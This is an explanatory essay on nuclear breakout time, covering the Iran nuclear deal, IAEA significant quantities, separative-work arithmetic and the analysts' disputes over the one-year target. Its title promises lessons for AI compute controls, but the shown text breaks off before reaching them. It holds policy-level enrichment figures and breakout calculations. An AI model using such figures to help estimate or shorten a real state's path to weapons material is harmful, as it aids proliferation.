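# Breakout time as a nonproliferation measure, and what the debate over it suggests for AI compute controls

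## What breakout time is and how one year became the target

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, once its leaders had decided to build a nuclear weapon as fast as they could. Governments and analysts use it to judge how close a civilian nuclear programme is to military use and how long outsiders would have to intervene. The term is used mostly in the long dispute over Iran. In 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA. American negotiators designed its limits on Iran's equipment and uranium to keep breakout time at a year or more.

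Breakout time starts with a political decision, which John Kerry, the US secretary of state during the Iran talks, described to senators as a decision to leave the agreed regime and race openly to enrich uranium. It ends when the state has enough material for one bomb. Kerry stressed that the state would still have no warhead, no means of delivery and no ability to test at that point, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014). In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former coordinator at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of US warheads, also distinguishes having the material from having a weapon, and says this stage is watched so closely because making the material is the slowest part of making a weapon.

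So a breakout time of two months does not mean that a bomb is two months away. People often confuse the two. In April 2015, an NPR interviewer speaking with the deputy secretary of state described breakout time as the time needed to make a bomb. The estimate also assumes that the state uses all its centrifuges and its whole stockpile, at sites that inspectors know about. It does not cover a state that works only at secret sites, which would take much longer, according to the former official.

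### Enrichment and one bomb's worth

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope. Only uranium-235 readily sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium normally has 90% or more.

Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Operators feed them uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at modest heat. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators run and connect them.

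Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU. An SWU is a measure of the work needed to separate one isotope from the other when turning a given feed into a given product and waste, not an amount of uranium. Engineers also state a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that a year's fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr would take about 100,000 SWU. That is the yearly work of some 126,500 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, at roughly 0.8 SWU each. The same 100,000 SWU would yield the material for about 25 simple bombs. Much of the trouble over Iran arises because a plant far too small to fuel one power station can still make enough material for nuclear weapons.

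Most estimates take their figure for one bomb's worth of material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with 20% or more uranium-235. The agency allows for unavoidable losses in processing and warns readers not to confuse a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use the figure for planning, and it does not specify how much material a particular weapon needs.

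Secondary sources often misstate the significant quantity slightly. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, equate it with 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but the IAEA's 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235 content. The difference is small at 90% enrichment, where about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, but it grows as enrichment falls. A significant quantity is nearly 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. Dividing a stockpile of 60% enriched uranium by 25 kg therefore gives far too many bombs.

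### The inspectors' clocks

The practice of comparing detection time with the time needed to make a bomb predates the Iran talks. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, IAEA inspectors aim for the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. To define "timely", the agency estimated how long a state would need to turn stolen or diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time.

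The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, has practised the process on dummy parts, and has made and tested the non-nuclear components of the weapon. It leaves out only the time to move the material and to assemble the device. From the conversion times it then derived targets for its inspectors, which the IAEA set out in the glossary's 2001 edition:

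| Material at the start | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The inspectors' detection goals only loosely match the time a state would need to make bomb parts. A state that started with bomb-ready metal could finish its parts about three weeks before the inspectors' goal ran out. The agency also set longer goals for countries where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. By 2022 it had softened its definition of detection time, from the maximum delay between diversion and discovery to an estimate of the time available for detecting a step toward a bomb.

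Breakout time is built on the same reasoning, but it differs in three ways. The IAEA's conversion times apply to a type of material wherever it is, while a breakout estimate is specific to one country's centrifuges and stockpile. Conversion time also includes making the finished metal parts, whereas breakout time ends once the enriched uranium has been produced. Finally, the IAEA's goal covers only detection, but a fact sheet from the Washington Institute treated the breakout time that a deal should secure as detection time plus "action time", the time it takes to bring Iran back into compliance. On this view, the IAEA's one-year goal for low-enriched uranium has little to do with the one-year target of the Iran talks, because the first is how long inspectors may take to discover a diversion and the second must also cover everything governments do afterwards.

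### From zero enrichment to a number of months

For years the United States held that Iran should not enrich uranium at all, but Iran did so anyway. Beasley and Mehvar (2024), in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, count 164 working centrifuges early in George W. Bush's presidency and about 19,000 roughly a decade later. In March 2013, at secret talks in Oman, American diplomats told their Iranian counterparts that the United States could accept limited enrichment. The former US official Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, describes a government with few better options. President Obama thought air strikes would set the programme back three years at most and drive it underground, and the other powers in the talks already favoured letting Iran enrich a little.

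This concession made breakout time important. As long as the demand was zero enrichment, nobody needed a unit for measuring how much was too much. Once some enrichment was to be allowed, negotiators had to weigh a thousand centrifuges against a tonne of uranium, and months of breakout time gave them a common scale for both. The former official in Defense One compares the inputs to sliders. A deal can allow more uranium and keep the same breakout time if it allows fewer machines. Beasley and Mehvar describe the same shift in terms of policy, with the six powers now trying to slow Iran's path to a bomb rather than make a bomb impossible.

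In late 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think-tank, was already estimating Iran's breakout time at two to four months, as The Forward reported. *On the Eve of an Uncertain Negotiation*, written by the end of 2013 by a retired French ambassador to Tehran (Nicoullaud, 2013), describes the argument that others drew from such estimates. They reasoned that inspectors and governments could not react effectively in so short a time, so Iran would have to come down to a few thousand IR-1 centrifuges and a minimal stock of low-enriched uranium. Nicoullaud doubted that the estimates had much practical value, but the deal Iran accepted a year and a half later roughly matched those terms.

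Kerry discussed breakout time on the public record on 8 April 2014, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The chairman, Robert Menendez, had read a press report that the talks might aim for a breakout time of six to twelve months, and he did not think that was enough to justify unravelling the sanctions. Kerry replied that the working figure at the time was about two months. He would not commit to accepting six to twelve months, but said that "even that is significantly more" and that the negotiators would try for the longest period they could get. He also played down the role of sanctions in an actual breakout, saying that the United States would most likely respond at once if Iran openly broke an agreement and raced to break out.

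Within a year Kerry had replaced the range with a minimum. By February 2015 he was repeatedly promising to move Iran from about two months to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The former official in Defense One recalls that the guidance to the American team was one year of breakout time, held for a decade or more. It is not obvious how this fits with Kerry's testimony. Either the guidance hardened after April 2014 or he was leaving himself room to bargain in public. Eizenstat writes that the year was meant to give the United States time to mobilize an international response, possibly including military action. That explains why the Americans wanted a long breakout time, but not why they wanted twelve months rather than nine or eighteen.

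### Iran disputes the clock, then bargains over it

Iran first responded publicly by disputing the estimate. In June 2014 a quasi-official Iranian website published an eight-page study of how long a breakout would "really" take, and Iran's foreign minister and chief negotiator, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promoted it on Twitter as debunking a myth. In the study's scenario, which the Iran Primer's *Nuclear Timelines* describes, re-piping the cascades for high enrichment would take at least six months, and inspectors would notice at the very start. Producing the material would take another 12 to 18 months, for a total of 18 to 24 months, compared with Kerry's estimate of two. Building a plant to make uranium metal and then shaping the metal would bring the total to at least three years.

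Part of this gap came from different definitions. As The New York Times' *Building Nuclear Weapon Would Take Years, Not Months, Iran Says in Report* (2014) pointed out, the Americans meant the time to make the material, while most of the Iranian study dealt with the whole process of building a weapon. American negotiators allowed perhaps another year for building the weapon after the material was ready. But the two sides also disagreed about the material alone, which the Iranian study said would take 18 months and the Americans said would take two. The Iranian study plainly overstated the time by counting only the 9,000 or so centrifuges then running and leaving out about 10,000 more that Iran had installed but not switched on. American officials also objected that Iran could do many of the steps at the same time.

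Still, the study was a concession. Iran had previously refused to discuss breakout time, maintaining publicly that its programme was peaceful and that it had never looked into how long it would take to make enough fuel for a bomb. Now people in its nuclear establishment had published their own estimate, and the two sides were arguing over how long breakout would take.

By the end of 2014, Eizenstat writes, Kerry had convinced Zarif that Washington would not accept a deal with less than a year of breakout time. Beasley and Mehvar give the same account, citing Kerry's memoir, so this is the American version of events. Iran accepted that the United States would insist on a year, but it did not have to agree that the demand was sensible or that the American way of calculating breakout time was right.

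Calculating breakout time was itself an obstacle in the negotiations. American scientists had a formula that estimated it in months from centrifuge numbers, stockpiles and Iran's general readiness, but the calculations were classified and relied partly on intelligence that the United States would not share. The Iranians brought their own estimates, so each side could say whether a proposed mix of centrifuges and uranium met the target, but neither could check the other's calculations.

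This loosened when new people joined the talks in February 2015: the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi. Moniz, a physicist, had been a young professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, when Salehi was a doctoral student there. The two met repeatedly one on one. Moniz had the support of the American weapons and energy laboratories, including Argonne and Livermore, according to officials quoted in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)*. One likely subject was the pipework between centrifuges, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer. Some layouts cannot produce bomb-grade uranium quickly, and inspectors would see anyone changing them. The Iranian study had made much the same point eight months earlier. Beasley and Mehvar credit the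 two scientists with finding technical compromises that met, or got around, both governments' political demands.

### The limits that were meant to add up to a year

The negotiators announced a framework in Lausanne on 2 April 2015. In *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the White House put Iran's current breakout time at 2 to 3 months and promised at least a year, for at least ten years. The joint statement that Zarif read out with the EU's foreign policy chief was much more general, and Zarif complained on Twitter that there was no need to "spin" with fact sheets so early. The final text, completed in July, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*. Its main paragraphs on enrichment set limits in machines, kilograms and percentages, and don't mention breakout time. The Americans calculated that those limits would produce a breakout time of a year.

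Iran agreed that for ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. The surplus machines would go into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. At Fordow, the underground site that Western intelligence had exposed in 2009, 1,044 IR-1s could stay in place, but for fifteen years Iran would not enrich uranium or keep nuclear material there. Research on more advanced centrifuges could continue within limits, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium.

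By the Wisconsin Project's figures, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges perform about 4,000 SWU of work a year, and making a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU, so Iran would need roughly a year. Starting with low-enriched uranium would take considerably less time, because enriching uranium to just 4% takes more than half the work of enriching it to 90%. Iran held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium in early 2015.

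So the second main limit was on the stockpile. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It would sell any excess abroad in return for natural uranium, or dilute it to the natural level. Because the 300 kg includes the fluorine, it contains only about 203 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg is uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so a dash would have to begin largely with natural uranium. The stockpile limit was due to last five years longer than the centrifuge limit, and the White House promised the full year of breakout time only for the ten years in which both would apply.

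## How breakout time is estimated and why estimates disagree

The one-year figure comes from a simple division. The numerator is the enrichment work that Iran would still have to do to get one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, and the denominator is the work that its centrifuges can do in a year:

Breakout time in years = SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

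Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published estimates in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* a few days before the Lausanne framework. He put the work needed to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity at about 5,000 SWU, and the output of an IR-1 centrifuge at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. With the 5,060 machines the deal later allowed, this work would take almost exactly a year at his higher output figure and about 16 months at his lower one. At the time, the press expected Iran to keep around 6,500 machines. Heinonen calculated that this many machines, at 1 SWU a year each, would take about nine months, well short of the American target. He said it was important to know what parameters Washington had used.

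The US government never fully explained how it calculated the one-year breakout time. Moniz's statement on the framework gave the limits on centrifuges and uranium and the resulting estimate, but not the steps between them. Outsiders had to reconstruct those steps, sometimes by calculating how many centrifuges a given breakout time would require. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* started from official statements that Iran, with 9,000 centrifuges and plenty of low-enriched uranium, could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months. It calculated that Iran would need roughly 30,000 IR-1 centrifuges to do the same in four weeks.

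Two analysts can also reach the same answer from different assumptions. The Wisconsin Project calculated a year for the same 5,060 centrifuges, but it assumed only 4,000 SWU of work and 0.79 SWU per machine per year. Compared with Heinonen, it assumed that a bomb needs less material, which shortens the time, and that each machine does less work, which lengthens it. These differences happen to cancel, so the agreement on "about a year" was weaker evidence than it looked. Combining Heinonen's 5,000 SWU with the Wisconsin Project's machines gives 15 months, while combining the Wisconsin Project's 4,000 SWU with Heinonen's machines gives nine and a half.

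### Why the stockpile matters so much

The work still needed depends heavily on how enriched the state's uranium already is, because most of the effort in enrichment comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20%, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other 993. Reaching 90% then requires removing only about 27 more. Separative work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern.

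Simon Henderson showed how strong the effect is in a 2021 article for the Washington Institute, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. A hypothetical plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year that starts with uranium enriched to just under 20% could produce about 12 significant quantities a year, so the first would take one month. The other two times in the table below follow from his figures for the same plant.

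| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 170 | None | 9.5 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 63 | 63% | 3.5 months |
| 19.75% enriched | 18 | 90% | 1 month |

The plant is the same in every row. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". A country that enriches to 20% for a research reactor has done nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb, whatever it intended.

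Even small changes in a stockpile's enrichment level affect breakout time. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, calculate that holding a stockpile at 4.5% instead of 3.5% can cut breakout time by 15 to 20%. The estimate also drops sharply once a state has enough low-enriched uranium to produce a whole significant quantity, because the state no longer has to enrich any natural uranium.

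Analysts disagree about how much time an ample stockpile of low-enriched uranium saves. For the 9,000 centrifuges that Iran was running in early 2015, Heinonen estimated six to seven months from natural uranium and three months from low-enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's estimates for the same number of centrifuges were 6.8 months and 1.6 months, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how much uranium-235 analysts assume the state will leave in the waste. A state with uranium to spare can leave more, which uses up the stockpile faster but requires less enrichment work.

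By the Wisconsin Project's figures, breakout would take 2.9 months with 5,060 centrifuges and as much low-enriched uranium as they could use, so without the stockpile limit the deal would have left Iran's breakout time roughly unchanged. The 300 kg that Iran could keep would still save about 800 SWU by Henderson's figures, or two months' work for the permitted centrifuges. Dividing the remaining work by their output, at 1 SWU per centrifuge per year, gives about ten months, so the official estimate of one year needs some further assumption.

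The stockpile limit was also easier to exceed than the limit on machines, since Iran could do so just by continuing to enrich uranium. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his August testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Albright (2015) expected the permitted centrifuges to produce about 100 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, a third of the stockpile limit. David Albright is president of the Institute for Science and International Security, the think-tank whose estimates The Forward had reported in 2012. He thought a few hundred extra kilograms would shorten the breakout time by a few to several months, and that a stockpile of more than about 1,200 kg would bring it below six months.

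A year later Heinonen was more alarmed. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, he wrote that breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months if production continued at the same rate. By Albright's figures, Iran would need at least nine months to build up enough uranium for that. On either estimate, Iran would have to stop shipping out or diluting its surplus, and inspectors would be measuring the stockpile throughout.

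### How much work a centrifuge does

The governments, as well as outside analysts, disagreed about the IR-1's output. Heinonen and Henderson collected the competing figures in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* in June 2015. The United States used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran used 0.66. Yet Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, had said in August 2014 that the machines yielded a little under 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting by the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which includes the fluorine, so his figure would be about 1.3 in the usual measure.

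If 5,060 machines must do 5,000 SWU of work, breakout takes 18 months using Iran's figure for each machine's output and nine months using Salehi's. Heinonen and Henderson estimate seven or eight months using Salehi's figure, which is plausible if Iran also uses its permitted stockpile. Disagreement about the output of a machine that Iran had been running for eight years could therefore double or halve the estimated breakout time.

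Inspectors' data could not fully settle the question. The IAEA knew how much enriched uranium the plant produced, but it counted the working centrifuges only during inspections. The Wisconsin Project points out that a rise in production might mean that each centrifuge was producing more, or that more centrifuges were running between visits. Iran might also have been deliberately running its centrifuges below capacity.

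Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the talks, doubted this last possibility. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, he argued that Iran had wanted to present the world with a large stock of enriched uranium as an accomplished fact, so it had every reason to run its centrifuges as hard as it could. He thought an average of 1 SWU was reasonable. This seems right about the past, but a state that has decided to dash may run its centrifuges harder, accepting wear and breakages that it would avoid in normal operation.

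Heinonen and Henderson concluded that the deal should limit Iran's total installed capacity to 5,000 SWU a year, not just the number of centrifuges. The final text kept the limit on the number of centrifuges but dealt with part of the problem. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the deal, the deal required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a way of measuring centrifuge performance, so that a significant improvement in the IR-1 would break the limit.

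### Real plants are slower than the division

The calculations so far are for centrifuges that run without faults in the best possible arrangement. Henderson acknowledges that his one-month example depends on perfect performance, which he says would be unlikely even without the foreign sabotage that has repeatedly hit Iran's plants. Albright and Burkhard argue that such simple calculations seriously underestimate breakout time for a programme like Iran's.

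They give several reasons. Iran arranged its cascades to make reactor fuel, and they are less efficient at making bomb material. Some centrifuges break. Switching the plant over also takes time, and one of their estimates includes about two-thirds of a month without enrichment. To correct for the inefficiencies, they use computer simulations of Iran's plants that the Institute ran over several years with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia.

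The corrections are large. Heinonen estimated that Iran would have a breakout time of seven to eight months with 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. The Institute estimated a year with 6,000 IR-1s and the same amount of uranium. The difference of 500 centrifuges explains less than one month of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the difference in method.

This also helps explain how the official estimate could be a full year when the simple division, with the permitted stockpile included, gives about ten months. Albright told the senators that for about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, his institute estimated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12. He understood from American officials that their methods gave similar results. *Uranium* likewise says that the official one-year estimate was based on the existing layout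 of the cascades and the observed performance of the IR-1, which was several times lower than its theoretical capacity. If Iran improved either the layout or the performance, it would need less time.

Analysts also differ on whether the number should be a best guess or a worst case. Albright in 2015 treated the average as the best indicator and the minimum as the worst case. Albright and Burkhard in 2020 described their estimates as a "realistic minimum", which allows for ordinary breakage but not for the many other delays in Iran's programme. A worst case is useful to a government that wants to know how late it can leave a decision, but it is a poor forecast. *Uranium* argues that Iran could not have been confident of any precise figure either, because it had never practised making highly enriched uranium.

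### The centrifuges in storage

The most disputed input was whether to count the centrifuges that Iran would switch off. Under the deal, Iran would put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into monitored storage, including about 1,000 IR-2ms, a newer model with roughly three to five times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1. Months before the deal, the Foreign Policy Research Institute objected that the official estimate assumed Iran would expel the inspectors and race for a bomb but leave all these machines in storage for a year.

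How much this matters depends on how quickly Iran could reinstall the dismantled centrifuges. Moniz told the Senate that reinstalling everything would take two to three years. Salehi said in 2016 that Iran could restore its earlier capacity within 45 days, and Heinonen found it plausible that Iran could reinstall all the centrifuges in that time.

Iran's record suggests that Moniz was much closer to right. Nephew notes that during its fastest expansion, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after that. At that pace, roughly 500 a month, putting back the 11,000 or so machines removed from Natanz would take almost two years. Iran would be in more of a hurry this time and would not have to manufacture the machines, but it would have to work about fifteen times as fast for Heinonen's reading of Salehi's claim to hold. Nephew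 also points out that technicians who rush tend to wreck centrifuges.

Iran would not need all of them, though. Albright assumed that it could reinstall two cascades a month, or about 340 machines, a slower pace than it had managed in 2013. He estimated that breakout time would fall from at least 12 months to nine or ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, and to six or seven if it started with the IR-2ms. Adjusting the simple division for the growing number of machines gives similar results, about nine months in the first case and seven in the second. A thousand IR-2ms at 4 SWU each would nearly double the permitted plant's capacity, and on Albright's assumptions Iran could have them all running within three months.

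Albright thought that a fall to nine or ten months mattered little given all the uncertainties, but that six or seven months contradicted what the administration was telling Congress. Albright and Burkhard later reported that senior US Energy Department officials had confirmed to one of them several times that the estimates differed because the department assumed Iran would not bring back the IR-2ms. For the deal as it stood in January 2016, the calculator that the two analysts used in 2020 gives 12.4 months under that assumption, even with the IR-1s returning, and seven to eight months without it. The 12.4-month figure is two or three months longer than the one Albright had given the Senate for what looks like the same case, so the Institute's own method was not exact to within a month or two either.

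The department's assumption is the hardest to defend of all those behind the official one-year estimate, though it had some basis. Iran had never run the six cascades of IR-2ms it had installed in the main plant at Natanz. But it had run one for years in the pilot plant next door, and a state racing to build a bomb would surely try its best machines first. The issue came up again when diplomats tried to revive the deal in 2022, and JINSA (2022) objected that Iran would then be storing about 1,850 advanced centrifuges that it already had in operation.

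### Three months or twelve

The sharpest public dispute over the estimate began on 23 June 2015, when Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in The New York Times that the coming deal would leave Iran with a breakout time of about three months, not twelve. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, who had been President Obama's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, replied in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They noted that even the most sceptical Israeli government analysts had not made so extreme a claim. Nephew's article for Brookings was also largely a reply to Kuperman.

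Kuperman set out his steps in a rejoinder, the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He accepted that the official assumptions lead to a breakout time of about a year, but he disputed those assumptions. First he halved the amount of material Iran would need for a bomb, which cut the estimate from twelve months to six. Then he assumed Iran would convert part of its stock of nearly 20% enriched uranium from solid form back into gas, which cut it to four. Finally he assumed Iran would reinstall its stored centrifuges, beginning with the IR-2ms, which cut it to three.

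The halving accounts for six of the nine months. Kuperman was right that nobody, including the IAEA, had presented a significant quantity as the minimum for a bomb. Allison and Samore replied that only an expert bomb-maker could manage with less. Nephew called the point about material Kuperman's most salient argument, but thought that a country risking so much on its first weapon would not gamble on a smaller amount. These are judgements about the skill of Iran's engineers and its leaders' willingness to take risks, which enrichment calculations cannot settle.

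But if the assumed amount of material changes, it has to change in both estimates. Kuperman compared his estimate of three months under the deal with the official estimate of two to three months before it, and concluded that the deal would buy very little time. The official estimate assumed a full significant quantity. If Iran needed only half as much, its breakout time in 2015 was already little more than a month, and the deal would still have multiplied it severalfold. Kuperman's argument shows that breakout time under the deal might be short, but not that the deal barely changed it.

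Estimates can also get longer if the analyst assumes a state wants more than one bomb. Kuperman's critics doubted that any state would break out for a single bomb, and he replied that Obama, not he, had made one bomb the test. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) counted the material for at least five warheads when they estimated how soon Iran could have a small arsenal. The amount of material an analyst counts can therefore lengthen or shorten the estimate considerably, even if the assumptions about centrifuges stay the same.

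Kuperman's second step was reasonable in June but mostly out of date by mid-July. Iran had more than 200 kg of nearly 20% enriched uranium in solid form, as powder, scrap and reactor fuel. Kuperman cited an estimate by Albright's institute that converting 16% of it back into gas would cut a twelve-month breakout time to about eight months. That small share would have a large effect because it contained more than a quarter of a significant quantity of uranium-235, and nine-tenths of the enrichment work had already been done.

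Allison and Samore replied that Moniz had already ruled this out. He had said in April that Iran would have to dilute its excess enriched uranium or ship it out, as the Washington Examiner's *Moniz* reported. Nephew made a similar case from the American fact sheet, which put Iran's stock at 10,000 kg. He reasoned that because Iran had never had that much in gas form, both that figure and the new 300 kg limit must include solid uranium.

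Both replies dealt better with the uranium enriched to about 3.5% than with the much smaller stock enriched to nearly 20%, which Kuperman had in mind. The fact sheet did not mention the smaller stock. Two days after the op-ed, Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told senators that keeping the breakout time at twelve months depended critically on how much of the near-20% uranium Iran could keep and how easily Iran could access it. He also said the administration seemed willing to let Iran keep most of it, as long as Iran mixed it with aluminium for reactor fuel.

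The final text closed most of the gap. It required Iran to make any uranium oxide enriched to between 5% and 20% into fuel plates for its research reactor, transfer it abroad or dilute it to 3.67% or less. Albright thought this seemed adequate and expected most of the material to leave the country. Iran also agreed that for fifteen years it would not build or operate a plant for turning fuel back into gas. Finished fuel did not count towards the 300 kg limit, so a small gap remained, but it was far short of the one Kuperman had feared.

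The two sides were closer on the stored centrifuges than they sounded. Allison and Samore conceded that reinstalling the centrifuges was not "a prohibitively lengthy task" and might take weeks or months. Their main answer was that inspectors would catch Iran immediately. Kuperman correctly pointed out that this was irrelevant, since breakout time measures an open dash. Nephew agreed that it would be laughable to expect Iran to use only its 5,060 permitted machines, and objected only to the idea that it could use the rest quickly.

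This is Kuperman's best point, but he made surprisingly little of it. The stored machines take only one month off his estimate because he had already cut the breakout time to four months, which left Iran little time to install them. In a twelve-month breakout, Iran would have far more time to install machines, and each could run for longer. On the Institute's figures, reinstalling the IR-2ms would by itself cut the estimate to between six and eight months, assuming that Iran needs a full significant quantity and starts with the stockpile that the final text allowed. That is much less than the administration promised, but still at least twice the breakout time before the deal.

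## The case for a one-year margin and the dispute over its expiry

American officials defended the year as time to act. Blinken (2015), then deputy secretary of state, told a House committee in *Update on Iran Negotiations* that a breakout time of at least a year would leave "more than enough time to detect and act" if Iran broke the deal. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015) divided the year into three tasks for outsiders: establishing whether Iran was trying to build a weapon, deciding which diplomatic, economic and military steps to take, and carrying them out.

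The fullest account of how governments would respond to signs of a breakout is *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Einhorn, 2014), a Brookings report by a former State Department official that predates the one-year target. Einhorn expected governments to begin with the mildest measures. If the evidence was ambiguous, the IAEA and others would first try to clarify it. Diplomats would press Iran privately to stop. The IAEA's board might then refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which would debate sanctions or force, while the United States and others imposed their own sanctions. Military action would come last, because its legitimacy would depend heavily on whether governments had exhausted the alternatives. Einhorn thought the non-military steps alone "could take many months", and that there was a case for a breakout time long enough to allow for them.

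So the year was mainly meant to give the United States time to stop Iran without bombing, rather than time to prepare an attack. Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, recalls that before the deal, when Iran needed only a few months, the United States already knew it could stop a dash by force. The nine or ten months that the deal added were for an effort by the whole government to compel Iran to stop.

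This is hard to reconcile with Kerry's 2014 testimony. He expected an immediate response to an open dash and thought sanctions would make little difference. If he was right, most of the year would go unused. But Einhorn's main concern was what Iran's leaders would expect. They might count on months of diplomacy, but they could never be sure of them, since force might come soon after detection. A long breakout time could therefore deter them even if the United States never meant to wait that long.

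### Why a year and not six months

Nobody in the American government seems to have published an argument for twelve months in particular. Einhorn writes that there is "no definite answer" to how long breakout time should be, and that the range of six to twelve months came from speculation outside government. He thinks the right length depends on how early inspectors would notice a breakout attempt and how heavy a penalty Iran would expect, and that a shorter time is enough if detection would be early and the penalty heavy. He calls the choice a political judgement. Nephew, who took part in the negotiations, similarly writes that officials judged a year to be reasonable but "not necessarily the minimum".

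In public the administration was much firmer. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015), Moniz called the year "an absolute, unshakeable requirement" and said that negotiators could adjust the numbers of centrifuges and kilograms as long as they preserved it. A negotiating team probably needs a fixed number, even one chosen by judgement. The number became a problem later, when people treated it as a threshold of danger. By 2019 the Trump administration was describing any fall below a year as unacceptable. Nephew objected that the risk would not rise sharply once breakout time dropped below twelve months, and that Iran could hardly avoid crossing a line whose position depended on assumptions it did not share with Washington.

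Still, one reason to prefer a year to six months comes from Menendez, who was arguing against the deal. In Iran Watch's transcript of the 2014 hearing, he says every set of sanctions had taken at least six months to become enforceable, and longer to enforce. If so, new sanctions would have no effect before a six-month dash ended, but they would have some time to work during a twelve-month one. The administration hoped to act faster by restoring old sanctions, and Moniz said no single country could block their return.

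The other reason is that the second six months were fairly cheap. Einhorn reproduces estimates by the Institute for Science and International Security for different mixes of IR-1 centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%:

| IR-1 centrifuges | 3.5% enriched uranium hexafluoride | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,500 kg | About 6 months |
| 6,000 | 500 kg | 12 months |
| 2,000 | 1,500 kg | 12–14 months |

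Iran could extend its breakout time from six months to twelve by giving up either two-thirds of its centrifuges or a tonne of low-enriched uranium. Iranian officials had publicly said they would dismantle no centrifuges, so uranium was much easier to ask for. There is no record of whether the negotiators reasoned this way, but the final deal, with about 5,000 working centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium, is close to the middle row.

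### Early notice and a long exposure

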